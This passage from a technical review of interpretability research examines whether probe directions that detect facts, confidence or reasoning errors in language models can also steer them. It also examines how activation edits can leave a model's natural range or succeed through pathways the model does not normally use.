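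Their steering experiment is better evidence about behaviour. Adding the weight vector of a correctness probe to Qwen2 7B lowered its error rate on 617 questions about common misconceptions from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models showed a similar pattern. A probe's weights can therefore steer a model towards correct factual answers, although Qwen2 answered only about 25 more questions correctly.

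Cho and colleagues also found that a simple detector worked as well as a trained probe. They reduced the hidden states to between two and eight dimensions related to correctness, then checked whether a state was closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones. This result is compatible with the finding that the mean difference is a poor detector, because reducing the dimensions had already discarded much of the noise that the Fisher discriminant cancels. In the full hidden states, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, similar to the range Sadeghi and Becker found.

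The direction also depended on the training questions. Probes trained on the misconception questions had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on other question sets, and training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the larger models. So there is little reason to expect a correctness direction computed from one kind of question to work for editing on another.

### Features that both detect and steer

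Sparse autoencoders may get around the gap because they use separate vectors for reading and writing. Each feature has an encoder vector (the role of w), which detects how active the feature is, and a decoder vector (the role of d), which gives the direction the feature adds to the hidden state. Steering uses the decoder vector.

This separation doesn't guarantee good steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models. Autoencoders with more interpretable features steered only slightly better, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. Choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering scores by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among features chosen this way, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

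In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got good results by labelling features more carefully. Earlier labels were language models' guesses, based on examples, about what a feature meant. Jørgensen and Hansen instead treated each feature as a probe and matched it to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the best-matched features and used a language model to rate whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and included the topic.

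With labels from several of the forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but a simple prompt worked better. The method also filtered features by their estimated effect on the output. Removing this filter made little difference, so features chosen only because they detected a topic could also introduce it. Some of the improvement may come from tuning the strength separately for each feature, since the earlier benchmark used one strength for all features.

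### Is the gap special to process states?

The gap between detecting and steering appears for birth years, which are stored facts, and for truthfulness and sentiment, which are neither stored facts nor process states. Emneby and colleagues were able to edit a model's knowledge of birth years by using a different direction from the ordinary probe's in the same layer. If they had tried only the ordinary probe, they could have concluded that this knowledge is readable but not editable.

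The gap in effect can even be smaller for a state that resembles a process state. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", the best detector had 73% to 100% of the mean difference's effect on uncertain errors, a larger share than it had for truthfulness. This may be partly because the best detector for "unknown" was closer to the mean difference.

This makes the failure of steering much less informative about Yuan and colleagues' claim. Steering along the weights of a probe trained on only 100 problems could easily have a weak effect even if the model uses its error signal to reason. But a poor choice of direction can't explain all the negative results, because patching whole states did not help either, and neither did mean differences or optimized directions in Nwadike and colleagues' small model.

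A better test in a large model would take the mean difference in activations between right and wrong attempts at the same problems, and compare it with other editing directions when their side effects are equal. The closest experiment so far is AdaRAS, in which Dong and colleagues found that editing neurons selected by average differences raised accuracy more consistently than editing neurons selected by probe weights. They did not match the side effects, however, so the advantage may come partly from a stronger edit.

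## When does an intervention break the model instead of testing it?

Even a small edit along a well-chosen direction can create a hidden state outside the model's natural range, which is the set of states it produces at a given layer and kind of token when it processes text without edits. Training fitted the later layers to states in this range, so we can't be sure how they will respond to a state outside it.

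When an intervention breaks the model, the output may become incoherent, which can look like evidence that the edited signal doesn't control the behaviour. Or the output may change as the researcher predicted, but through computation that the model doesn't normally use. The second outcome is harder to notice because the experiment seems to have worked.

### How an edit leaves the natural range

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and the natural ones fill a disc of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that among convex shapes (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points),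 only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. In all others, the value of one number limits which values of another can occur with it, and a swap can break that limit.

Blending two natural states can change both length and direction. If the two states have length one and are perpendicular, their average has a length of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Most transformers normalize the hidden state before each component uses it, which corrects the length but not the direction. The average still points halfway between the two states, and the model may never produce a state that points that way.

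Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move the hidden states of Llama models:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two conditions to each state.
- **Sparse autoencoders** replace each state with a reconstruction from its features.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** uses optimization to find a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, that changes the output as predicted when the researcher swaps its values between runs.

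Grant and colleagues compared the edited and natural states by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states. Some experiments use much stronger edits. They note that Lindsey and colleagues, who swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

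### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the natural range doesn't always matter. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call it pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive, because the edit then reveals little about how the model normally works.

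They illustrate the pernicious kind with a small circuit that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄. Each of its three units outputs its value if that is positive and zero otherwise:

unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The circuit adds the three outputs and assigns the state to class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural states, and the mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

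| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

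The edit moves both B states into class A, so it succeeds completely when judged by output alone. But the first B state gets there through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state, so it would be wrong to conclude that unit 3 helps the model recognize class A.

The last row, which follows from the same formulas, shows that the average of the two A states is not in class A. Blending two states can therefore produce one that lacks a property they share.

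An unnatural state can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edited state leads to class A in most contexts, but in others it leads to a third class that no natural state would produce there. Tests on a narrow set of prompts could miss this.

### The right output through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how swapping a single direction can produce such a false success. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns the input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes

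output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third number alone determines the output, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). A researcher replaces the state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two numbers, with the component from a run with input 5, whose state is (5, 0, 5). The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the edit didn't change the third number. The edit carried the difference between the runs from the first number into the second, which the network otherwise never uses.

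The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small with prompts that mention two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the last words are "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and it relies on a signal about which of the two names came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream and another in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They then swapped values between prompts with the names in opposite orders and measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that disappeared. A result above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

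| What the edit swaps | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three edits had similar effects. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output on its own. Swapping the block's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. If the block carried the signal, swapping its whole activation should have worked at least as well as swapping one direction.

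Fact editing can work in the same way. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an edit along one direction of an MLP block's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit's rewrite score fell below 0.001. So an edit like ROME's can create a new route to the answer in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact didn't show where best to edit it.

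Researchers dispute how often this happens. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in every MLP block that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, at least three quarters of the dimensions inside an MLP block have no effect on its output, so there are many disconnected directions. They consider the residual stream safer because everything the model passes on at a token goes through it.

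Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under it. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The definition is debatable because, if you describe the copying network's hidden state with rotated axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

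### Can researchers detect a wrong mechanism?

The dispute is hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows which edits succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers didn't change, but some edits activated them. To test whether an edit depended on a planted pathway, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped back.

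The tasks were to choose a verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Three versions of the pathway push individual neurons outside their usual range. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen then tested how well various measures identified the successful edits that depended on a planted pathway. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across models and tasks:

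| Measure | Neurons leave their usual range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edited state to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test for harmful divergence | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons to their usual range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards similar natural ones, then limiting them | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

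The most obvious check, distance from the natural states, was often worse than guessing. Edits that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than edits that worked properly, perhaps because a small push was enough to activate the pathway. This is a problem for software that relies on such distances, such as the library Nadaf (2026) describes in *reward-lens*. The library flags patched states by their Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each direction normally varies, and classifies the divergence as pernicious if the effect on the output is also large. But researchers also hope to see a large effect from a valid edit. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

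The better measures involve rerunning the model with neurons after the edit restricted to values that occur in natural runs with the same answer, then checking how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This works well when individual neurons behave abnormally, but no measure was reliable when only their combination was abnormal.

Optimization makes the problem worse because it favours any route that changes the answer. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in the 7B Qwen model.

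These results show that a search will often use a hidden pathway if one exists, but not how often such pathways exist in ordinary models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits with standard methods relied heavily on later neurons leaving their usual range, which suggests that this form of the problem is rare in these tasks. False successes in which only the combination of neuron values is unusual could still be common, because in the models with planted pathways the same check caught at most 2.6% of them, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which neurons left their usual range.

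There was one exception in the unmodified models. When the researchers stopped DAS from using the most important directions in the 7B Qwen model, about 30% of its successes on the verb task (49 of 154 in one setting) relied on neurons outside their usual range. The researchers couldn't confirm that these successes were false because the model had no planted pathways.

### What the collapse after blending shows

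When Yuan and colleagues blended hidden states from a correct solution into new attempts at the same problem, the model's reasoning collapsed. They take this as the strongest evidence that the error signal isn't causal. But a blend changes the error signal in a predictable way. If w is the probe's direction and a is the share of the correct state, the signal at the edited location is

w·h' = (1 − a)·(w·h_new) + a·(w·h_correct)

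A half-and-half blend therefore sets the signal halfway between its values in the two states. If accuracy depended only on this signal and changed steadily with it, accuracy with the blend would fall between the results for no edit and full replacement. In the 3B model, accuracy was 65% with no edit and 35% with full replacement, but 0% with the blend. In the 7B model, it was 33% in both of those conditions, but 7% with the blend. Both models did worst in the middle, where the state is least like either of its sources.

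This pattern suggests that the blended states were "incompatible with surrounding computation", as Yuan and colleagues say. An edit that breaks the whole computation can't show whether one part of the state mattered.

Mismatched tokens make incompatibility more likely. The next token may be "the" in the new attempt and "7" in the correct solution. Suppose the two states' scores for "the", "7" and a comma are (10, 0, 6) and (0, 10, 6). If the later layers carried an equal blend of the states through to the scores, those would be (5, 5, 6), and the model would write a comma, which neither state would have produced alone. Full replacement would give "7", which may not fit the new text but does belong to a coherent solution.

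Such mistakes add up over a long answer. If a blend gave each token a 2% chance of being an error that ruins the answer, the chance of getting through 300 tokens without one would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The real model is not this simple, but the example shows how a blend could reduce accuracy to zero even if the error signal played no role.

Subtracting only the error direction, which left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, caused no collapse in either model. This also suggests that the damage came from the other information in the blended states.

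Patching hidden states from reasoning into another run need not make the output incoherent. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes patching the state of a single chain-of-thought token into another run on school mathematics problems. Patches from some tokens made the output much shorter and still led to successful reasoning. These states may have carried useful content, such as an intermediate result, so the experiment doesn't show that an error signal can be edited.

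A fairer test of the error signal would swap only the component along the error direction, and only between tokens that play the same role in both solutions, such as the last token of a calculation. It would also need a control that takes the component from another wrong solution. If both swaps did equal harm, the harm would come from the disturbance rather than the change in the error signal.

### A natural-range check for confidence

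Kumaran and colleagues used this kind of control in their study of confidence ratings. They also swapped hidden states between questions with similar ratings, and they matched the questions by length so that the average difference was less than three tokens for the question and about half a token or less for the answer.

The test for whether the edits stayed within natural variation compared the change each edit made to a state with the differences between natural states at the same token. The hidden states at the line break after the answer are extremely similar across questions. In 95% of pairs, the cosine is at least 0.998, an angle of at most about 3.6 degrees. The lengths usually differ by no more than 10%.

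| Edit at the line break | Cosine with the original state | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker steering, towards high or low confidence | 0.999 | 0.96 or 1.04 |
| Stronger steering towards high confidence | 0.992 | 0.91 |
| Stronger steering towards low confidence | 0.994 | 1.10 |
| Replacement with an average state | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all their edits stayed within the natural range. By their own figures, the weaker steering and the replacement did, but the stronger steering, which turned the hidden state by 6 to 7 degrees, went slightly outside it. The main result doesn't depend on the stronger steering, since the weaker edits also moved the ratings in the intended direction.

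This check is limited because cosine and length are simple measures of distance, and Liu and Chen found that other measures of distance from the natural states failed to identify false successes. Equally large disturbances at the token after the line break had no effect on the ratings, so a disturbance isn't enough by itself to change them. But if later layers don't use that token, even a badly damaged state there would have no effect. The swaps are more convincing because they used states the model had produced, and there is no reason for general damage to move a rating towards that of the question the state came from.

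### Keeping edits within the natural range

The easiest repairs limit the size of an edit. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales each steered state to its original length and keeps its component along the steering direction within set limits. It also penalizes repetition, because steering can push a model into loops. The paper reports a consistent and sizeable benefit. But restoring the length doesn't fix a state that points in an unnatural direction, such as the average of two perpendicular states.

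Another approach is to change the edit's path. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the hidden states for each answer and found that the seven days lie in order around a loop. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Steering along a curve fitted through the averages instead takes the hidden state through Tuesday and Wednesday.

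The model's answers changed accordingly. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from one day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day. The researchers also measured how closely the distances between hidden states matched the distances between the model's output probabilities:

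| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

This is good evidence that a curved path can keep both the hidden states and the answers more natural. But these concepts have a known order, and the researchers could label every state. Fitting such a curve to errors would be much harder, because errors can take many different forms.

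Huang and colleagues introduced an earlier, different method, also called Manifold Steering, in 2025 to shorten reasoning. As Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, the method takes the mean difference between concise and verbose reasoning and projects it onto the directions in which hidden states vary most. The projection removes noise from the vector, but the edit still moves each state in a straight line.

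Li and colleagues argue that adding a single vector can match the mean of the target states but not their spread. Suppose that one number in the hidden state has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in verbose reasoning, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in concise reasoning. Adding 3 to every verbose state gives the right mean. But if both distributions are normal, about 69% of the shifted states fall outside the range from 2.6 to 3.4, which contains about 95% of the concise ones. The rule x' = 3 + 0.2x would match both the mean and the spread.

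FlowSteer learns a more flexible rule of this kind. A small network learns which way to move a state from any point between the two distributions, and the edit applies these movements in small steps. The steered states matched the concise ones about 5.4 times as closely as states steered with a single vector. In the best case, accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than with the next-best method and the model used 14.5% fewer tokens. FlowSteer was difficult to train because a few numbers in the hidden states are far larger than the rest. With ordinary standardization, accuracy fell almost to zero on several tests.

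A more general way to repair edited states is to learn what natural states look like, independent of any particular edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, on a language model's activations. The diffusion model can then move an edited state back towards natural ones. But Liu and Chen's results suggest that even if the state looks natural at the edited location, the language model may not use its normal mechanism.

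Researchers can also build the constraint into the search for a direction. Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective that penalizes each edited state for its distance from the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a 7B language model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less effective. In a small artificial task, directions learned with the penalty alone worked better on new classes than those learned with the usual objective. An average is not always a safe target, though, since the average of the two A states in Grant and colleagues' own circuit did not belong to class A.

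Liu and Chen instead penalize unnatural activity in the layers after the edit. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 with the more visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they kept DAS away from the model's real signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

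Grant and colleagues' penalty would be hard to apply to a reasoning error because it needs natural examples of the state that the edit should produce. In the milk problem, where the model multiplied 260 litres by 30, an example would have to come from a run that multiplied by 7. The model's state in that run would probably also contain information about the right calculation, so if the edit worked, the researcher would still have to check whether it changed the error signal or supplied the answer.

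## Is the comparison between facts and process states a fair one?

Yuan and colleagues contrast their failed edits with the success of methods such as ROME. This would be good evidence of a difference between error signals and facts if the experiments were otherwise alike. But a typical edit to a fact and a typical edit to an error signal differ in at least five other ways:

| | Typical fact edit | Typical error edit |
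|---|---|---|
| Source of the new answer | The editor supplies it | The model has to find it |
| Length of the output | One or a few tokens | Hundreds of tokens of reasoning |
| What changes | Weights | Hidden states |
| Origin of the vector | A search for a vector that produces the new answer | Probe weights or a difference of averages, the same for every problem |
| Standard of success | The output changes to the editor's answer | The output becomes correct |

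The choice between weights and hidden states probably matters least, because REMEDI changed facts through hidden states almost as reliably as ROME did through weights. Optimizing a vector isn't enough by itself, since the one Nwadike and colleagues trained to produce correct answers in ChainSearch didn't reliably improve the model's play.

The standard of success matters more. A ROME edit only has to change the model's output to count as a success. The ChainSearch edits had some success by that standard too, because they changed how the model searched. If ROME edits had to make the model's answers true, an editor who didn't know the truth couldn't use ROME.

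Long outputs make any edit harder, including one that supplies a value. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) studied problems in which the answer depends on a sub-answer defined by an equation in the prompt. When the model answered directly, replacing a whole hidden state with one from a paired problem changed the model's answer to that of the paired problem in 85% to 86% of pairs. When the model wrote a chain of thought, it restated the equation first. In a small check with 40 pairs, the same kind of replacement then never changed the sub-answer it wrote.

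*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) made a similar swap in the middle of a chain of thought. The researchers replaced the hidden state just before the model mentioned one candidate answer with the hidden state from just before it mentioned another. The model mentioned the inserted candidate next in 70% of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The experiment was exploratory and can't rule out a small effect on the final answer, but it suggests that an edit can control the next few words and then lose its influence, probably because the model can still read everything it wrote earlier.

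Steering can fail even when the output is short. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions each. They computed a mean-difference direction for wrong answers and steered both ways along it, at three strengths, just before the model wrote its first token. None of the 42 combinations of model and setting corrected any answers.

A result of exactly zero is surprising, because even random directions corrected a few errors in Sadeghi and Becker's abstention experiment. Roy and colleagues' edit may therefore have been too weak to change many answers, and their probes were poor detectors, with an AUROC of 0.73 at best. Their experiment is still a useful comparison because, like ROME, it concerns factual knowledge and short answers, and, like the edits to reasoning errors, it leaves the model to find the answer.

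### One bit and ten bits

Information theory explains why it matters who supplies the answer. If a share p of a model's answers is wrong, a perfect signal of whether an answer is right or wrong carries

H = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when half the answers are wrong, and 0.72 bits when a fifth are. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely answers takes log₂1,000, or about 10 bits.

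Suppose the weekly milk total could be any of 1,000 numbers. Learning that 7,800 is wrong leaves 999. More generally, a signal with two values can at most double the chance that the best guess is right, here from 0.1% to 0.2%. If there are only two possible answers, though, learning that one is wrong identifies the other as correct.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. For M equally likely answers and an error rate of ε, the output must contain at least

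log₂M − h(ε) − ε·log₂(M − 1)

bits about the right answer, where h(ε) is the formula for H above with ε in place of p. With 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 90% requires at least 8.5 bits. Subtracting an error direction can't supply that much, so the rest has to come from the model.

This argument applies only when the error signal is an edit's sole source of information about the problem. It doesn't explain why Yuan and colleagues' patching failed, since hidden states from a correct solution could have contained the answer or the steps leading to it.

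### How one bit can be enough

The argument also doesn't cover what the model does after the edit. The milk problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so an edit that only made the model recheck its work could still lead to the right answer.

A one-bit change, such as a choice between two prompts, can have a very large effect on a model's accuracy. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* compared two prompts for the same school mathematics problems, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking only for the answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 8.7% with the answer-only prompt and 84.6% with the reasoning prompt.

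The researchers then patched the hidden state of a single reasoning token into the last token of the prompt that asked only for the answer. For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, but the researchers tried every token at every other layer, which gives about 1,600 patches for a chain of 100 tokens. The success rates of different kinds of patch are more informative. Patches from verbs worked 42% of the time, while patches from the numbers used in calculations worked only 13% of the time. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the last quarter.

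The pattern fits better with patches that start the model reasoning than with patches that deliver the answer, which should have worked best with numbers and late tokens. Random vectors of the same length also succeeded in 20.7% of the cases where a real patch had worked, so disturbing the model's tendency to answer at once was sometimes enough.

An edit can also suppress something that interferes with the right computation. In a case study from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) multiplied too early and wrote 7 × 14 = 98. The researchers found an internal feature associated with multiplication that was unusually active at this step. When they suppressed it, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They didn't supply either number, but they knew which step was wrong and chose the feature with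 that error in mind.

Whether one bit is enough depends on what the model does next. One bit usually wasn't enough for the models Yuan and colleagues tested, since asking the models to revise only their wrong answers raised accuracy by just 1 point.

### Repairing a value that the prompt supplies

A fairer comparison would keep the output short and use errors where the model already represents the right answer. Several experiments in 2026 came close by asking models to retrieve a value from their prompt.

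Karim and colleagues used prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, followed by filler text and a question about the first key's value. The filler repeated the wrong value to make the task harder. With 256 tokens of filler, a 3B Qwen model often named the wrong word, but a probe on its final layer still identified the right one in 74% of those cases, compared with 2% for guessing.

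Restating the right value every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers at a distance of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. But this changed the prompt and supplied the answer again, so it doesn't show that editing the hidden state would work.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, did edit the hidden state. Their prompts paired six names with six tasks, added 256 tokens of code-like filler, and asked for the task that belonged to one name. The pairs were new in every prompt, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. A probe read the right task from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If it disagreed with the model's output, the researchers steered from one towards the other:

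h' = h + 0.5·‖h‖·u

Here u is the vector of length one pointing from the average hidden state for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer. When the two answers agree, there is no edit. One comparison edit steers towards the right answer from the answer key, and another steers in a random direction.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's answer | Errors repaired, right answer | Errors repaired, random direction |
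|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 88% | 7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 54% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 94% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 100% | 18% |

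Steering towards the probe's answer improved all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. It also spoiled 3% to 36% of the answers that had been right, because the probe sometimes misread them. Overall, this internal edit repairs errors without an answer key. The edits to reasoning errors failed, but this one works because the probe provides a specific answer rather than just a warning that something is wrong.

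Knowing the right answer isn't always enough to repair an error. In DeepSeek-Coder, steering towards the right answer repaired only 18% of errors, so editing at that location had little influence on the output. In the 1.5B Qwen model, the same edit repaired 94%, and the weak point was the probe.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, repeated the experiment on versions of Pythia 1.4B saved during its training:

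| Training step | Errors | Repaired, right answer | Repaired, probe's answer | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, even editing toward the right answer had almost no effect. By step 8,000, it repaired 80% of errors, while editing toward the probe's answer repaired only 19%. The vectors had the same strength and were built in the same way, so the gap comes from cases in which the probe chose the wrong answer. Knowing the right answer made the edit about four times as successful, though the kind of representation stayed the same.

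These experiments are limited as evidence about reasoning because the values were written in the prompt, whereas 1,820 has to be computed. When Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for values that a program computes, their probes mostly failed to beat simple baselines on the model's errors. In a task about moving objects between boxes, for example, probes read a box's original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but its current contents with at most 29%. In a test that involved tracking a variable through Python code, a probe often recovered the right value after an error, but it never beat the model's own output scores. If the model hasn't computed the right value, an editor has no target to steer towards.

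### Running part of the computation again

"Back-patching" is meant to repair an error without identifying the answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to recall first that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They selected questions that the model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

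Researchers suspected that the model sometimes finds the first answer too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. To test this, they saved a token's hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer. This gives the model more layers to finish the calculation.

For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The lowest rate was in Llama 2 13B and the highest in Pythia 6.9B. The inserted state comes from the model's own failed run, so the editor added nothing to it.

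But the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and they needed the answer key to know which one had. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which a state from a later layer can be put into an earlier one. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. Choosing one of 496 pairs can also convey up to log₂496, or about 9 bits, and picking one answer out of 1,000 takes only about 10. So the editor may be supplying the answer after all, through the choice of layers.

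Chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the successful pairs were concentrated in particular layers. At the last token of the prompt, for instance, moving states from high layers to low ones worked best. A fair test would choose the pair on one set of questions and use it on another. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical method and a chain of thought would work far better.

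The timing explanation is also uncertain. In Llama 3 8B, the performer's name became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. In the other five models, the difference was about two layers or less, and in two of them the name became readable slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that back-patching strengthens a fact the model had recalled too weakly.

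*CaKE* (2025), which tested back-patching on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also found that different failures need different edits. Back-patching helped most when a model failed inconsistently. When a model failed in every context, moving information from the end of the first step to the end of the prompt usually worked better.

### A rival explanation

These results suggest an alternative to the claim that facts and process states differ in kind. On this account, an edit works when the editor knows what the output should be, the model represents the target in a few dimensions, and later layers read the target from the edited location. The table compares these conditions with the results for five kinds of target.

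| Target | Is the wanted output known? | Few dimensions? | Do later layers read it? | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | Yes, the editor chooses it | Yes, one vector at one token is enough | Yes, at the end of the subject's name | The new answer almost always appears, but related answers often don't change |
| Value in the prompt | Yes, if the probe reads it correctly | Yes, one direction for each pair of values | Depends on the model | Repairs 10% to 67% of errors |
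| Confidence | Yes, higher or lower | Yes, one direction works | Yes at some tokens, no at others | Ratings and abstention change as intended |
| Effort | Yes, longer or shorter | Mostly | Usually | Length changes, but accuracy may rise or fall |
| Correctness of reasoning | No, "correct" doesn't specify a step or an answer | Unclear, since directions transfer poorly between tasks | Unclear | Small gains at best, often none |

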